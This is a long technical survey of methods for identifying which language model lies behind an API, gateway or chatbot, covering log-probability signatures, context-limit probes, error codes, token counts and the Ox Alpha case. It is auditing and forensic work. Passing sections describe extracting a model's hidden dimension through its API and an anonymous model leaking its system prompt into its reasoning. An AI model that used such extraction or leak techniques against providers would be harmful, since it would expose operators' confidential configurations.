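Ellis and colleagues developed NightVision, a method for APIs that return only the chosen token's log-probability. They use strange prompts, such as mixtures of emoji, Braille and mathematical symbols, that leave the model very uncertain about the next token. They sample each prompt many times at a temperature of 2 to get a wide range of tokens, each with its log-probability. Then they keep the tokens that appeared for nearly all the prompts, drop the prompts missing any of those tokens, and analyse the resulting matrix much as the 2024 teams did.

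On 32 open models with hidden dimensions between 576 and 4,096, the estimate had an average error of 23%. It was exact for four models and within 10% for 12. For Llama 3.1 8B, even the largest number of samples was too small, and the estimate fell well below the true value of 4,096. With this average error, it is hard to distinguish 4,096 from 5,120, but the estimate would usually separate 1,024 from 4,096.

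The cost is prohibitive for most audits. The median was about 400 billion tokens per model, or $400,000 at $1 per million tokens. This was 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 method would have needed. NightVision also uses response times to estimate the number of layers and parameters, with an average error of about 53% for models of at least 3 billion parameters. Ellis and colleagues ran all these tests on models they hosted themselves, and they say the timing method still needs testing in varied server environments.

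### What the hidden dimension can identify

A matching hidden dimension is weak evidence that two models are the same, because developers often choose the same round numbers. Pythia 6.9B, LLaMA 7B, Llama 3 8B and Olmo 3 8B all have a hidden dimension of 4,096. Successive versions of a model usually share one too, since changing it would mean replacing matrices throughout the network.

The measurement is more useful for ruling candidates out. Suppose a reseller advertises Llama 3 70B, which has a hidden dimension of 8,192, and the auditor measures 4,096 using 10,000 varied prompts. Rounding errors and corrupted outputs can't explain the shortfall, because they add dimensions. The model could in principle use only half its dimensions, but GPT-2 Small, the one clear case of unused dimensions in Carlini and colleagues' test, measured only 11 below its actual hidden dimension. A reading of 8,192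 for a model that should have 4,096 would be weaker evidence of substitution, because a mixture of models or a disguise could also cause it.

Log-probabilities can also reveal the number format in which a server calculates the logits. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues search for a constant that, when added to all 20 log-probabilities, gives values that a particular format can store exactly. They found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used a 32-bit format, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit one. The method needs only one request and no logit bias. It could rule out a claim that an endpoint passes requests to a particular closed service, but it is less useful for identifying open-weight models, because each host can choose its own format.

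### The logit space as a signature

Two models with the same hidden dimension almost never have the same logit space. In the toy model, the logits always satisfy three rules: green = blue + red, black = blue − red, and white = 2 × blue + red. The logits (2, 1, 3, 1, 5) satisfy all three. The logits (2, 1, 3, 1, 4) do not satisfy the third, so they must have come from another model, even if that model also has a hidden dimension of two.

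Finlayson and colleagues (2024) call this space the model's image and use it as a signature. To check whether a candidate model produced an output, they measure the distance from the output to the candidate's image. They tested a complete output from a version of Pythia 70M saved partway through training, and it fitted only that version, not the ones saved just before and after.

Unlike a direct comparison of log-probabilities, this test isn't affected by a hidden prefix. The prefix changes the internal vector $h$ but not the matrix $W$, so the output stays in the same space. An auditor could therefore recognise a model behind a system prompt that would make Model Equality Testing or the rank-based test fail. If the logits change but the space doesn't, either the prompt has changed or the developer has retrained only the earlier layers.

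A match shows that two models share a final matrix, or at least the space it spans, but they could still differ in their earlier layers. A mismatch is poor evidence against a common origin, because light fine-tuning that includes $W$ changes the space. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest provider could fine-tune a model this way to avoid detection.

The auditor needs more than $d$ log-probabilities from one position, which usually means thousands, so a list of 20 is far too short. Fedzechkina and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Basri and Jacobs that the softmax bottleneck doesn't restrict the top logits when the list is reasonably short, so almost any 20 values could fit almost any large model. The list reveals the total probability of the unlisted tokens, as *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-$K$ Censored API Access* (2026) points out,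 but not how that total is divided among them.

### Signatures that are harder to forge

Anyone who can measure a model's logit space can also invent outputs that lie in it, so a saved list of log-probabilities that lies in that space does not prove that the model produced a particular reply. Finlayson and colleagues' 2025 paper therefore uses a stricter property. Nearly all current models rescale the internal vector to a standard length before the final multiplication, which places it on a sphere. The final layer stretches and rotates that sphere into an ellipse with $d$ dimensions, and every complete output lies on the ellipse's surface.

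In tests on outputs from Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss, each adjusted to fit the other models' logit spaces, the model that had produced an output was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude. The test could even distinguish the final version of Olmo 2 from the one saved just before it.

To forge this signature by any known method, an attacker first has to work out the ellipse, which takes about $d^2/2$ complete outputs. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, collecting them would have cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and $16 million for a model the size of Llama 3 70B. Calculating the ellipse from these outputs would take thousands of years for the largest model, according to a rough extrapolation.

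An outside auditor faces the same difficulty and can't check a closed model's ellipse without its final-layer weights. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that developers give the ellipse to a trusted third party, who could settle disputes about whether a model had produced a harmful output. An attacker could still reuse genuine outputs in a different order, so the third party would also need to check the reply as a whole. If the weights are open, anyone can check or forge the signature.

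In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) used only the order of the tokens, from most to least probable. The softmax bottleneck makes most orders impossible. With seven tokens and three dimensions, for example, a random matrix allowed only 352 of the 5,040 possible orders. They obtained 100 complete rankings from a late version of Pythia 70M, and after one more training step the model could no longer produce any of them.

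Part of a ranking can be enough to rule out a model. The first 2,481 tokens of one ranking from Olmo 3 8B were enough to show that it couldn't have come from the Instruct version of the same model, and finding that point took about 30 minutes of computing. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues also proved that constructing a matrix to fit a given set of rankings is in a class of problems with no known fast solution. The proof covers the hardest cases, and nobody knows how difficult a typical case would be.

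| Signature | What the API must reveal | What the checker needs | Difficulty of forging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit space | More than $d$ log-probabilities at one position | The final matrix, or about $d$ complete outputs | Easy once the space is known |
| Ellipse | Log-probabilities for more than $d$ tokens at one position | The final-layer weights | Very expensive for large models |
| Token order | The order of hundreds or thousands of tokens | The final matrix | No known practical method |

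A list of 20 tokens is too short for the third method, but an API can reveal the order of more tokens indirectly. If callers can ban tokens, an auditor can ban the top token, record the one that replaces it, ban that too, and continue down the ranking. Carlini and colleagues had suggested replacing logit bias with a ban list because the change would stop their attack. The 2026 paper found that complete rankings still reveal the hidden dimension, so a ban list protects it only if the list is kept short. Reading the first 2,481 places for one prompt would take 2,481 requests, which is affordable, but the last request would have to ban 2,480 tokens. An API with a limit of 300, as OpenAI had for biases, would stop the auditor after the first 301 places.

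## Context limits, error messages and identifiers

An API's size limits, error messages and identifiers come mostly from the server, so they usually reveal more about the operator than about the model. The main exception is the number of tokens an API counts for an image or a video, which depends largely on the model's design.

| Trait | Where it usually comes from |
|---|---|
| Maximum input | The operator, within a length that the model's training supports |
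| Maximum output | The operator |
| Validation errors | The operator's own software or the serving program |
| Reply identifiers | The serving program or gateway |
| Tool-call identifiers | The serving program, or the weights in some models |
| Accepted parameters | The serving program and the operator |
| Image and video charges | The model's vision encoder and its settings |

### Finding the context limit

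The context limit is the largest number of tokens that an endpoint accepts in one request, usually counting the reply as well as the input. An auditor can measure it by sending longer and longer messages, each with a marker at the start:

1. Begin the message with a random code, such as "The code is 7F3Q". Add filler text, then end with a request to repeat the code.
2. Set a low output limit.
3. Double the length of the filler until the server returns an error or the reply lacks the code.
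4. Try a length halfway between the longest success and the shortest failure, and repeat until the range is narrow enough. If the limit lies between 131,072 and 262,144 tokens, seven more requests will narrow it to a range of 1,024.
5. Compare the result with the limits that the candidate's developer and hosts publish.

The low output limit matters because some servers reserve space for the longest reply the caller allows. An endpoint with a context limit of 1,048,576 tokens would accept only 917,504 input tokens if it reserved 131,072 for the reply.

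The marker is there because some servers shorten a long message without notifying the caller. They often drop the oldest text, which removes the code but leaves the question in place.

| What happened | Error | Code in the reply | Input count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message fitted | No | Yes | Rises with the length |
| The server refused it | Yes | No reply | Usually none |
| The server shortened it | No | No | Usually stops rising |
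| The model overlooked the code | No | No | Rises with the length |

A server that counts the tokens before it shortens the message would produce the last pattern too. The auditor can check for this by placing a different code every few thousand tokens and asking the model to repeat them all. If the server drops old text, the missing codes will form an unbroken run at the start. Some gateways cut the middle of a message instead, which would leave the first code in place.

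A server may refuse a long message because it exceeds a limit on tokens per minute or on request size in bytes, rather than the context limit. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) has separate error codes for an overlong prompt (1261) and too many requests (1302). If the error doesn't give the reason, the auditor can wait and try again, then switch to filler with fewer bytes per token. A context limit will stay at the same number of tokens in both tests.

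Sometimes the error message includes the limit. In 2024, a GitHub user reported an error from a third-party API for GPT-4o. The request was for up to 59,812 output tokens, a number the user had not set, and the error message read "This model supports at most 4096 completion tokens". An auditor should therefore start with a request that is far too large, especially as many services don't charge for refused requests.

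### Why limits are weak evidence of a model

A model's developer trains it on texts up to a certain length, and its replies may become unreliable beyond that. An operator can set a lower limit to save memory. For each token in a conversation, the server stores numbers that the network will need again, in what engineers call the key-value cache. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, each with eight key-value heads that store two vectors of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, this comes to

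$$80 \times 8 \times 2 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes per token.}$$

A conversation of 131,072 tokens takes up about 43 gigabytes of memory, and one of 32,768 tokens takes up about 11. With the lower limit, the operator can serve roughly four full-length conversations in the memory needed for one at the higher limit.

Two hosts can offer the same weights with different context limits. Featherless lists Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash with a limit of 256K tokens, while Doubleword lists it with 1.0M. A limit below a candidate model's published one is therefore poor evidence against that candidate. A limit well above the published one is better evidence against it, provided the model can still find codes placed throughout a text of that length, although operators can extend some models beyond their original context length.

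Many unrelated models have the same context limit. Developers often extend the context by repeatedly doubling it, which gives powers of two such as 131,072 and 1,048,576, and competition encourages them to match one another's advertised figures. Hunter Alpha, an anonymous model on OpenRouter, had a limit of 1 million tokens, according to NDTV's *Mysterious 'Hunter Alpha' AI Goes Viral*. It turned out to be from Xiaomi, but Z.ai's GLM-5.3 also has a 1-million-token limit. The exact figure is a little more useful than the rounded one, since "1M" can mean either 1,000,000 or 1,048,576.

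### Error messages

To compare errors, the auditor sends a few deliberately invalid requests to the unknown endpoint and to known hosts. One might omit the message, another might set the temperature to a word, and a third might use an invented speaker role. The auditor saves the complete response, including the HTTP status (the standard number for a web request's outcome), field names, error code and exact wording.

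Operators use quite different formats:

| Operator | Documented error format |
|---|---|
| Z.ai | A four-digit code, such as 1210 for an invalid API parameter or 1214 for an invalid value in a named field |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | A "type" in words, such as "content_filter", and a message |
| Alibaba Cloud | A code with two spellings, such as "InvalidApiKey" and "invalid_api_key" |
| UCloud | The type "invalid_request_error" with UCloud's own code, such as "param_error" |

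The formats for the last three come from Kimi's *错误说明* ("Error descriptions"), Alibaba Cloud's *Error codes* and UCloud's *Error Codes*. The auditor should compare every field, because UCloud's errors combine a type that OpenAI also uses with a code that is UCloud's own.

An error can come from any of several programs between the caller and the model. A gateway may reject a request before it reaches any provider, or replace the provider's error with its own. The auditor can look for requests that the gateway accepts but the provider rejects, such as one that sets a valid field to a value outside the provider's range. If several known providers return the same error through the gateway but different errors when called directly, the gateway is probably generating the shared error.

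A few errors depend on files that come with the weights, such as the chat template. Some models' templates require messages to alternate between the user and the assistant, and raise an error when a caller breaks this rule. NVIDIA documents the same rule for GLM-5.1 on its service. Testing the same weights on a second host would help show whether the rule comes from the template or from NVIDIA.

### Identifiers and accepted parameters

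Most APIs give an identifier to each reply and to each tool call, which is a structured request from the model to run an outside program. OpenAI's chat reply identifiers start with "chatcmpl-", and Anthropic's start with "msg_". The "chatcmpl-" prefix doesn't prove that a reply came from OpenAI, because many other services use OpenAI's format so that customers can switch to them without rewriting their software.

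This compatibility layer is often part of the serving program. Hugging Face gives instructions for running GLM-5.3-Flash with SGLang, a free server program, and for calling it through an "OpenAI-compatible API". The server program vLLM also starts its chat reply identifiers with "chatcmpl-". An operator can offer two formats for one model, as Cloudflare does by serving Kimi K2.5 through its own type of address and an OpenAI-compatible one. The OpenAI-style identifiers in Quasar Alpha's replies pointed to the right developer, but a Chinese model on an ordinary vLLM server could have had similar ones.

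The characters after the prefix can say more than the prefix. Suppose that one server builds identifiers from 62 letters and digits, while another uses only the 16 hexadecimal digits (0–9 and a–f). The chance that ten characters from the first server would all happen to be hexadecimal is

$$\left(\frac{16}{62}\right)^{10} \approx 0.0000013,$$

or about one in 760,000. A single identifier can therefore distinguish the two programs, but neither result reveals the weights, and a gateway may replace the identifier with its own.

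Some tool-call identifiers come from the model. Kimi K2 generates them in the form "functions", the tool's name and a number. The operator's software can replace this identifier, so its presence is stronger evidence for Kimi than its absence is against it. Some of Mistral's chat templates reject tool-call identifiers that aren't exactly nine letters or digits long. An auditor can return a tool result with a longer identifier and see whether it causes an error.

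Accepted parameters are the settings a caller can include in a request, such as temperature or reasoning effort. The auditor can send each setting separately and record its allowed range, but acceptance doesn't prove that a setting works, because many servers ignore fields they don't recognise. A setting with a visible effect is a better test, such as a reasoning switch, which should change the number of reasoning tokens. Operators of many different models copy OpenAI's settings, so only an unusual setting or range is much help in identifying the family.

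### Image and video charges

A model that accepts images has a vision encoder, which turns an image into tokens that the network processes alongside text tokens. The encoder typically divides the image into squares, so the token count depends on the size of the squares and on any resizing beforehand. Suppose encoder A uses one token per 28-by-28-pixel square and encoder B uses one per 32-by-32-pixel square. For an 896-by-448-pixel image, A needs $32 \times 16 = 512$ tokens and B needs $28 \times 14 = 392$.

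The auditor sends the same text with and without an image and subtracts the input token counts, as with a probe string, to find how many tokens the image adds. Repeating this with images of several sizes and shapes shows how that number grows. It often stops growing at some size because the server shrinks larger images. The operator may have changed that maximum, so the token counts for small images are better evidence of the encoder.

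For video, the charge also depends on how many frames per second the server samples. The auditor should vary the length, frame rate and resolution separately, since two encoders could result in the same charge for one clip by coincidence. Some services charge a flat fee per image or use a separate formula for billing, in which case the auditor can't infer anything about the encoder from the charge.

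### The Ox Alpha case

On 20 August 2026, OpenRouter and the coding tool OpenCode began offering a free anonymous model called Ox Alpha. OpenRouter named the provider only as "Stealth". The model accepted text, images and video, with a context limit of 1,048,576 tokens and a maximum output of 131,072, according to King of Computer Media's *Anonymous model “牛來” Ox Alpha appears on OpenRouter* (2026).

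Asking Ox Alpha directly would not have settled its identity, because other models have confidently named the wrong developer. In Dejan's *Ox Alpha is GLM*, Dan Petrovic asked the model how many words were in the previous message, and it copied its system prompt into its visible reasoning. The prompt instructed it to identify itself only as "ox-alpha", from an undisclosed organisation. When Petrovic sent the prompt back as a user message, the model correctly replied that it was GLM, made by Z.ai.

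The prompt may also explain the 75 extra tokens that Xi found on Ox Alpha. It had 56 words plus punctuation, which is about the right length. Running it through GLM's tokenizer with the chat template would test this.

Joseph Elstner compared Ox Alpha's token counts with those of known tokenizers on 95 strings. The GLM-5 vocabulary matched on all 95, the older GLM vocabulary on 84, and the best candidate from another developer on 46. A Ukrainian news report, 24 Канал's *Тепер ми знаємо, хто стояв за вірусною ШІ-моделлю Ox Alpha*, also gives the 95 matches. Elstner traced the few discrepancies in his work to the handling of control-token strings.

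Other testers got similar results. Tabbit's *Jonathan Turner* (2026) summarises a post that collected their measurements, though Tabbit could not reopen the original to check it. GLM-5.3 matched the token count on all 50 strings, while Xiaomi's MiMo matched on 18, Gemini on 11, and DeepSeek and Kimi on nine each. These results made a GLM tokenizer very likely but did not show who operated the model.

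Ox Alpha returned Z.ai's error code 1214 when Elstner sent it malformed requests. In a control test, GLM weights hosted by another company returned errors in a different format, so the code didn't come with the weights or the tokenizer. The code was therefore separate evidence that Z.ai was running the server.

| Possible explanation | GLM-5 token counts | Z.ai error codes |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai serves its own model | Yes | Yes |
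| Another company serves GLM weights | Yes | No |
| Another company serves its own model with GLM's tokenizer | Yes | No |
| Z.ai serves another company's model with a different tokenizer | No | Yes |
| A reseller forwards requests to Z.ai | Yes | Yes, if it keeps the original errors |

Only the first and last explanations fit both results without further assumptions. The last was less likely because Z.ai had no public model that matched Ox Alpha, so a reseller would have needed private access to a new model. GLM-5.3 accepted only text, and the vision model GLM-5V-Turbo had a context limit of 200,000 tokens. Neither test could rule out that Z.ai was hosting another company's model that used GLM's tokenizer.

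Tabbit reports that the errors also showed signs of Java and Spring, a framework for Java servers, and were byte-for-byte identical to GLM-5.3's. Java and Spring alone would be weak evidence, since thousands of companies use them. Internal names in an error can be equally misleading. For example, BigModel, Z.ai's Chinese developer platform, calls its chat request "ChatCompletionRequest", but vLLM uses the same name. Z.ai's numbered codes are much less common.

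Video token counts linked Ox Alpha to Z.ai's vision models. Testers sent four clips to Ox Alpha and GLM-5V-Turbo, and the counts were 296, 296, 884 and 1,064 tokens on both. King of Computer Media puts the rate at about 147 tokens per second. The difference between 296 and 884 is 588, exactly four seconds of video at that rate, so the figures are at least consistent. Four clips are a small sample, but the testers also found that both models sampled frames and responded to changes in resolution in the same way.

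This was evidence of a shared encoder or shared video settings, but the two services could still have been running different models. Z.ai might also have combined GLM-5.3 with a separate vision model behind one address. The token counts and charges alone couldn't distinguish that setup from a new model that handled both text and video.

Two other clues were weaker than they seemed. King of Computer Media says that Ox Alpha's refusal of audio ruled out MiMo, which accepts it, but an operator can switch audio off. Much better evidence against MiMo is that 32 of its 50 token counts differed from Ox Alpha's. The same article notes that Ox Alpha and GLM-5.3 accepted the same parameters on OpenRouter, but unrelated models with similar server software could do so too.

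Zaobao's *智谱“认领”神秘AI模型Ox Alpha 使用量超DeepSeek一倍* reports that the technology site Wccftech first linked Ox Alpha to GLM, then added that it might be one of Microsoft's unreleased MAI models. That would fit the evidence only if Microsoft had used GLM's tokenizer and Z.ai's servers.

On 26 August, Z.ai told Bloomberg that Ox Alpha was a new version of GLM and released the model as GLM-5.3-Flash. The company also said that all requests during the test had run on Chinese-made chips, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026). Zaobao describes Z.ai's work to serve the model on a large cluster of these chips, which is consistent with what the error codes had suggested about the operator.

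The release also showed that the vocabulary had revealed little about the network. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters and uses 18 billion for each token, while GLM-5.2 has 744 billion and uses 40 billion. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* also describes a different mixture of attention layers and a new vision encoder. Yet Ox Alpha's token counts had fitted GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 equally well. The vocabulary pointed to the GLM-5 line, but the counts could not have revealed a smaller model with a new design.

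Anyone can now host GLM-5.3-Flash, so a new anonymous endpoint with the same token counts and video charges could belong to any operator. Error 1214 would still suggest requests were reaching Z.ai's servers, and another host's error format would suggest they were not, unless a gateway had rewritten the errors.

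## Which signals survive a wrapper

Testers identified Ox Alpha from token counts, video charges and error codes that OpenRouter passed on to them. Most wrappers pass on less. A company that builds a chat product needs the model's text and perhaps a token count for its own accounts, so it has little reason to pass other data on to users. The signals most likely to survive are those that testers can observe just by sending and reading text, such as mistakes on under-trained tokens.

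### Five ways to reach a model

The developer's own API gives the tester the most information. Each reply usually comes with an identifier, usage figures and, where the developer offers them, log-probabilities. The tester can set the system prompt, temperature and output limit, and can stream the reply. Some developers restrict these settings. Bruckner planned to limit replies to 12 tokens, but several developers' chat endpoints rejected limits below 16. Requests to switch off reasoning in OpenAI's o-series models also failed.

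A gateway can forward nearly all of this. For each of 326,047 responses from OpenRouter, Bruckner recorded the provider's name, the model's name, the cost and the usage figures, including cached tokens. The tester can also choose the provider. Parikh did so for every endpoint in the audit and turned off fallbacks so that OpenRouter could not send a failed request to another provider. But a provider may ignore a setting that the gateway accepts. Some of Bruckner's providers left reasoning turned on, and it used up the output limit. Some flagship models used about 40 to 60 output tokens for a one-word answer without showing any reasoning, which would spoil attempts to find token boundaries by capping the reply.

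A reseller's API usually copies the format of a well-known API, and the reseller's server rebuilds the model's reply in that format. It may create its own identifier, recalculate the usage figures and replace the error messages. If the original API uses a different format, log-probabilities and unusual fields disappear unless the server converts them. The tester can usually still send a system prompt, a temperature and an output limit, though the reseller may ignore them. Asking for a long story with a limit of 20 tokens will show whether the limit works.

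When a product has its own backend, the web page or app sends the message to the company's server, which adds instructions, earlier messages and sometimes documents before it calls the model. The server normally passes on only the text of the model's response and adds its own data, such as a conversation number or credit balance. The tester controls the message and any options on the page, but not the system prompt, temperature or output limit. The browser's developer tools show everything the server sends to the page, so the tester should check them for fields left in from the model's API.

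In a plain chat window or messaging bot, the tester sees only the text and roughly when it arrives. The messaging service sets its own limit on message length and usually delivers each reply whole. The delay includes the time taken by every program in the chain, so timing is a poor guide to the model.

The table assumes that nobody is deliberately hiding the model. A dishonest operator could fake any of the fields.

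| Signal | Developer's API | Gateway | Reseller's API | Product with a backend | Chat window or bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities, hidden dimension | Survives where the developer offers log-probabilities | Degrades: some providers leave them out | Degrades: format conversion often drops them | Gone: the page needs only text | Gone: only text arrives |
| Usage figures | Survives: the developer bills by them | Degrades: some replies lack them, as Chen found | Degrades: the reseller may recalculate them | Gone: the backend keeps them, though a credit balance may reflect them | Gone: only text arrives |
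| Identifiers and errors | Survives: they come from the developer's server | Degrades: the gateway may replace them | Degrades: the reseller's software may write its own | Gone: the backend writes its own | Gone: only a general error appears |
| Context limit | Survives: the server enforces it | Degrades: the gateway may shorten messages | Degrades: the reseller may set a lower limit | Degrades: hidden text takes up part of it | Degrades: the app's own limit usually comes first |
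| Token boundaries | Survives: output limits and streams show them | Survives: output limits still work | Degrades: the reseller may ignore limits or regroup the stream | Degrades: only the stream is left | Gone: replies arrive whole or as an animation |
| Under-trained tokens | Survives: the text arrives unchanged | Survives: gateways normally forward text unchanged | Survives: resellers normally do the same | Degrades: filters may block odd strings | Degrades: the app may also alter characters |
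| Control-token strings | Survives if the server parses typed markers | Survives if the provider parses them | Degrades: added filters may delete them | Degrades: the page may also hide them | Degrades: the app may also hide them |
| Text normalisation | Survives: few programs can alter the text | Survives: message text normally stays the same | Survives: the same applies | Degrades: the web form may cause the change | Degrades: the messaging app may cause it |
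| Preferred answers | Survives: hidden prompts are usually short | Survives: the questions look like normal traffic | Survives: the same applies | Degrades: instructions and topic rules change answers | Degrades: message limits also reduce the sample |

### A protocol for a plain chat window

A full test takes well over a hundred messages, so the tester should first find out how many the service allows.

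1. Start a new conversation for each test. Ask a few ordinary questions within the product's subject and save the exact replies, their times and the wording of any refusal.
2. Ask the bot to copy a line that contains two spaces in a row, a deliberate misspelling and a long s (ſ). Paste the reply into a program that shows each character's Unicode number. If the long s has become an ordinary *s*, ask for character U+017F by number. If the bot can now write it, the reply path preserves the character, and the change happened before or inside the model.
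3. Run the repeat-back test, with its comparison strings, on under-trained tokens from each likely family. Word the request to suit the product. A shopping assistant might accept the strings as product codes, and a travel bot might accept them as booking references.
4. Run the control-token test, including its invented marker, other developers' markers and hyphenated copies. The hyphens matter here because many markers contain angle brackets, which a web page may treat as formatting code and hide.
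5. Find the longest message the service accepts, using two kinds of text.
6. Watch how the reply arrives. Pieces smaller than words may be tokens, while a steady letter-by-letter flow is probably an animation. A complete reply after a long wait may mean that the service checks or rewrites the text first, or just that it doesn't stream.
7. Ask one-word or multiple-choice questions several times each and count the answers.
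8. Send the same messages to reference models under a system prompt like the product's, and repeat the most informative tests on another day.

The message limit in step 5 is often a number of characters that the product's developers chose, which reveals nothing about the model. A limit in tokens is more useful. To tell them apart, the tester can fill one message with copies of the string 123456789012345 and another with copies of the 15-character Chinese sentence from the Pony Alpha test, one copy per line. If the limit leaves room for $N$ tokens and each line uses $t$, about $N/t$ lines fit. Dividing the number of Chinese lines by the number of digit lines removes the unknown $N$:

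$$\frac{N/t_{\text{Chinese}}}{N/t_{\text{digits}}} = \frac{t_{\text{digits}}}{t_{\text{Chinese}}}.$$

The token counts from Dean's test, plus one token for each line break, give these ratios:

| What the service limits | Chinese lines ÷ digit lines |
|---|---|
| Characters | 1.00 |
| Bytes | 0.35 |
| Tokens, with GLM-4's tokenizer | 1.25 |
| Tokens, with Qwen2.5's tokenizer | 2.00 |
| Tokens, with DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer | 0.75 |
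| Tokens, with Llama 3's tokenizer | 0.50 |

The result identifies the tokenizer that enforces the limit, but a product may use a standard library for this instead of the model's own tokenizer. Codes placed throughout the message will show whether the service shortened it, as in the context-limit test.

### Filters, retrieval, routing and rewriting

Many services filter messages before the model receives them. Li and colleagues ran the questions from earlier identification methods through several common filters. One of these methods, LLMmap, uses eight fixed questions. One filter rejected three of them as prompt injections, and another rejected four as jailbreaks. Across 18 system prompts, an off-topic filter rejected 92% of LLMmap's questions but only 6% of the questions that Li and colleagues had written to suit each service.

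If a filter blocks a message, a tester may mistake the refusal for the model's failure to copy a string and count it as evidence for a family. Identical refusals to very different strings suggest a filter, especially if they arrive faster than normal replies. A dishonest operator could also use a filter to recognise published test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Bruckner's answer is to write new versions of the questions for each audit, which requires collecting new answers from the reference models. Parikh's results suggest that no particular set is essential, since random sets of 40 questions identified the model 89% to 94% of the time.

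A service that uses retrieval searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt, which can change the model's preferred answers. Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) found in *CAPTA* that a change of task alone could do this. When asked to choose a museum exhibit, MiniMax-M3 most often chose dinosaurs in a neutral setting, but when the task was about flights, it chose something related to space in nine of ten replies. The service could also retrieve an article about another company's model, and the bot might then claim to be that model. If the service reports token counts, passages of varying length would make the gap between its counts and a reference model's vary, as a different tokenizer would.

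Source links are signs of retrieval, as are facts newer than the model's training data. The tester can also ask the same question twice, once with a word that should match the product's documents and once with an invented word that shouldn't. If the answers keep differing over repeated tests, the documents are probably affecting them.

Some services route messages to several models, perhaps sending easy questions to a cheaper one. A mixture can then look like a model that isn't there. Suppose model A always copies two test strings correctly, model B always fails on both, and a router sends 40% of messages to B. Each string fails 40% of the time, as it would with a single model C that fails at random on 40% of attempts. Putting both strings in one message separates the explanations, assuming that C's failures are independent:

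| Result | Router between A and B | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 60% | 36% |
| One wrong | 0% | 48% |
| Both wrong | 40% | 16% |

Parikh found that one of 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash may have used several servers with different settings. It reasoned on 38% of calls, while 11 others reasoned on at least 99% and three never did. Routing can also contaminate the reference answers. Parikh collected these through OpenRouter's default routing and later estimated that 17% of the answers for Mistral Small 3.2 had come from the endpoint that failed the audit. With new reference answers from chosen providers, the four mismatches remained, and 90 of the 91 matching endpoints that Parikh could recheck still matched.

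A service might send each reply through a second model that changes the tone or translates it, and the tester may then identify the wrong model. If the second model mangles a rare string that the main model copied correctly, the failure points to the second model's family. The copying test in step 2 helps detect this rewriting, because the second model will often correct the misspelling or remove the double space. The tester should be cautious about any result if the bot can't return a plain sentence unchanged.

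### How well text identifies a model under instructions

Parikh tested the effect of a system prompt by asking 14 models 31 one-word questions and comparing the answers with profiles of 94 models, all recorded without a system prompt.

| System prompt | 10 questions, asked twice | 20 questions, asked twice | 31 questions, asked twice | 31 questions, asked four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
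| "You are a helpful assistant." | 60% | 82% | 89% | 94% |
| "You are Ava, a friendly assistant." | 56% | 74% | 86% | 91% |

The two prompts lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 points, but collecting more answers recovered much of the loss. Each prompt was one sentence long and didn't tell the model to hide its identity or keep to one subject, so a real product could lower accuracy more. Other tests can be much more fragile. Parikh cites *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026), in which a one-sentence instruction about tone reduced a clone-detection score on short structured replies from 0.978 to 0.547.

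Li and colleagues tested more realistic prompts for services such as coding help, medical advice and shopping. Their method, AdaptPrint, compares the service with each candidate in three ways:

- It asks both the same question, written to suit the service.
- It gives the candidate part of the service's reply to continue, then compares the continuation with the rest of the original.
- It asks both a follow-up question, with the earlier exchange as context.

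AdaptPrint scores similarity in both meaning and wording. With three starting questions, it picked the right model out of 27 in 80.6% of cases and ranked it in the top three in 90.3%. With one starting question, it picked the right model in only 56.0% to 65.7% of cases. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 48.1% when its reference answers all came from models with one general system prompt. It scored 78.2% when the reference models had varied system prompts and there were only 12 candidates, a test in which AdaptPrint scored 87.0%. The earlier method's higher score with varied prompts is a good reason to give the reference models a prompt like the product's.

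AdaptPrint identified at least eight of the 12 test models under each of the 18 prompts, two of which imitated a retrieval service. Li and colleagues also tried it on a public chatbot, a Python helper on the site Poe, and correctly identified the model as GPT-4o mini. The bot's page named the model, so they could check the answer, but one success is little evidence of accuracy on live services. AdaptPrint assumes that the service doesn't switch models during the test.

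Ordinary conversation can be enough to identify a model when there are few candidates. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) had a small Qwen model talk to six models under 40 system prompts. A classifier that used word patterns, punctuation and message length identified the model from a few turns with 98% accuracy. It distinguished gpt-oss-20b from gpt-oss-120b with 95% accuracy. But choosing among six models is much easier than choosing among 94. The training and test conversations also came from the same collection, so the classifier had probably seen the same system prompts during training.

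White and colleagues could not test this on live services because the operators don't disclose their models. Instead, they tested how well they could tell whether two conversations came from the same source. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a pair from the same source scores higher than a pair from different sources, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For five airline chatbots, they removed the airlines' names and the first replies, and randomised details such as destinations. A single pair of conversations then gave an AUC of 0.867, and combining 50 pairs raised it to 0.927.

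For suspected scammers on social media and WhatsApp, the AUC was 0.96, but repeated scripts had inflated it. It fell to 0.81 after White and colleagues removed the repeated messages, although their introduction gives 0.87. In a separate test, having GPT-4o mini reword every reply reduced the AUC by 0.10, and using ten pairs raised it back to 0.94. The method could therefore still link conversations to one another after rewording, but these results don't show that it can name the model behind a reworded reply.

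### Models inside agents

A website can sometimes identify the model behind a visiting agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task) without seeing the agent's conversation. Yan and colleagues had a weather service ask agents multiple-choice questions before releasing its data. They asked each model 20 times to choose one of six African animals. GPT-5.6 Luna always picked the giraffe, and Kimi K2.6 always picked the lion. Claude Sonnet 5 picked the elephant 18 times, and Gemini 3.7 Flash picked the zebra 17 times.

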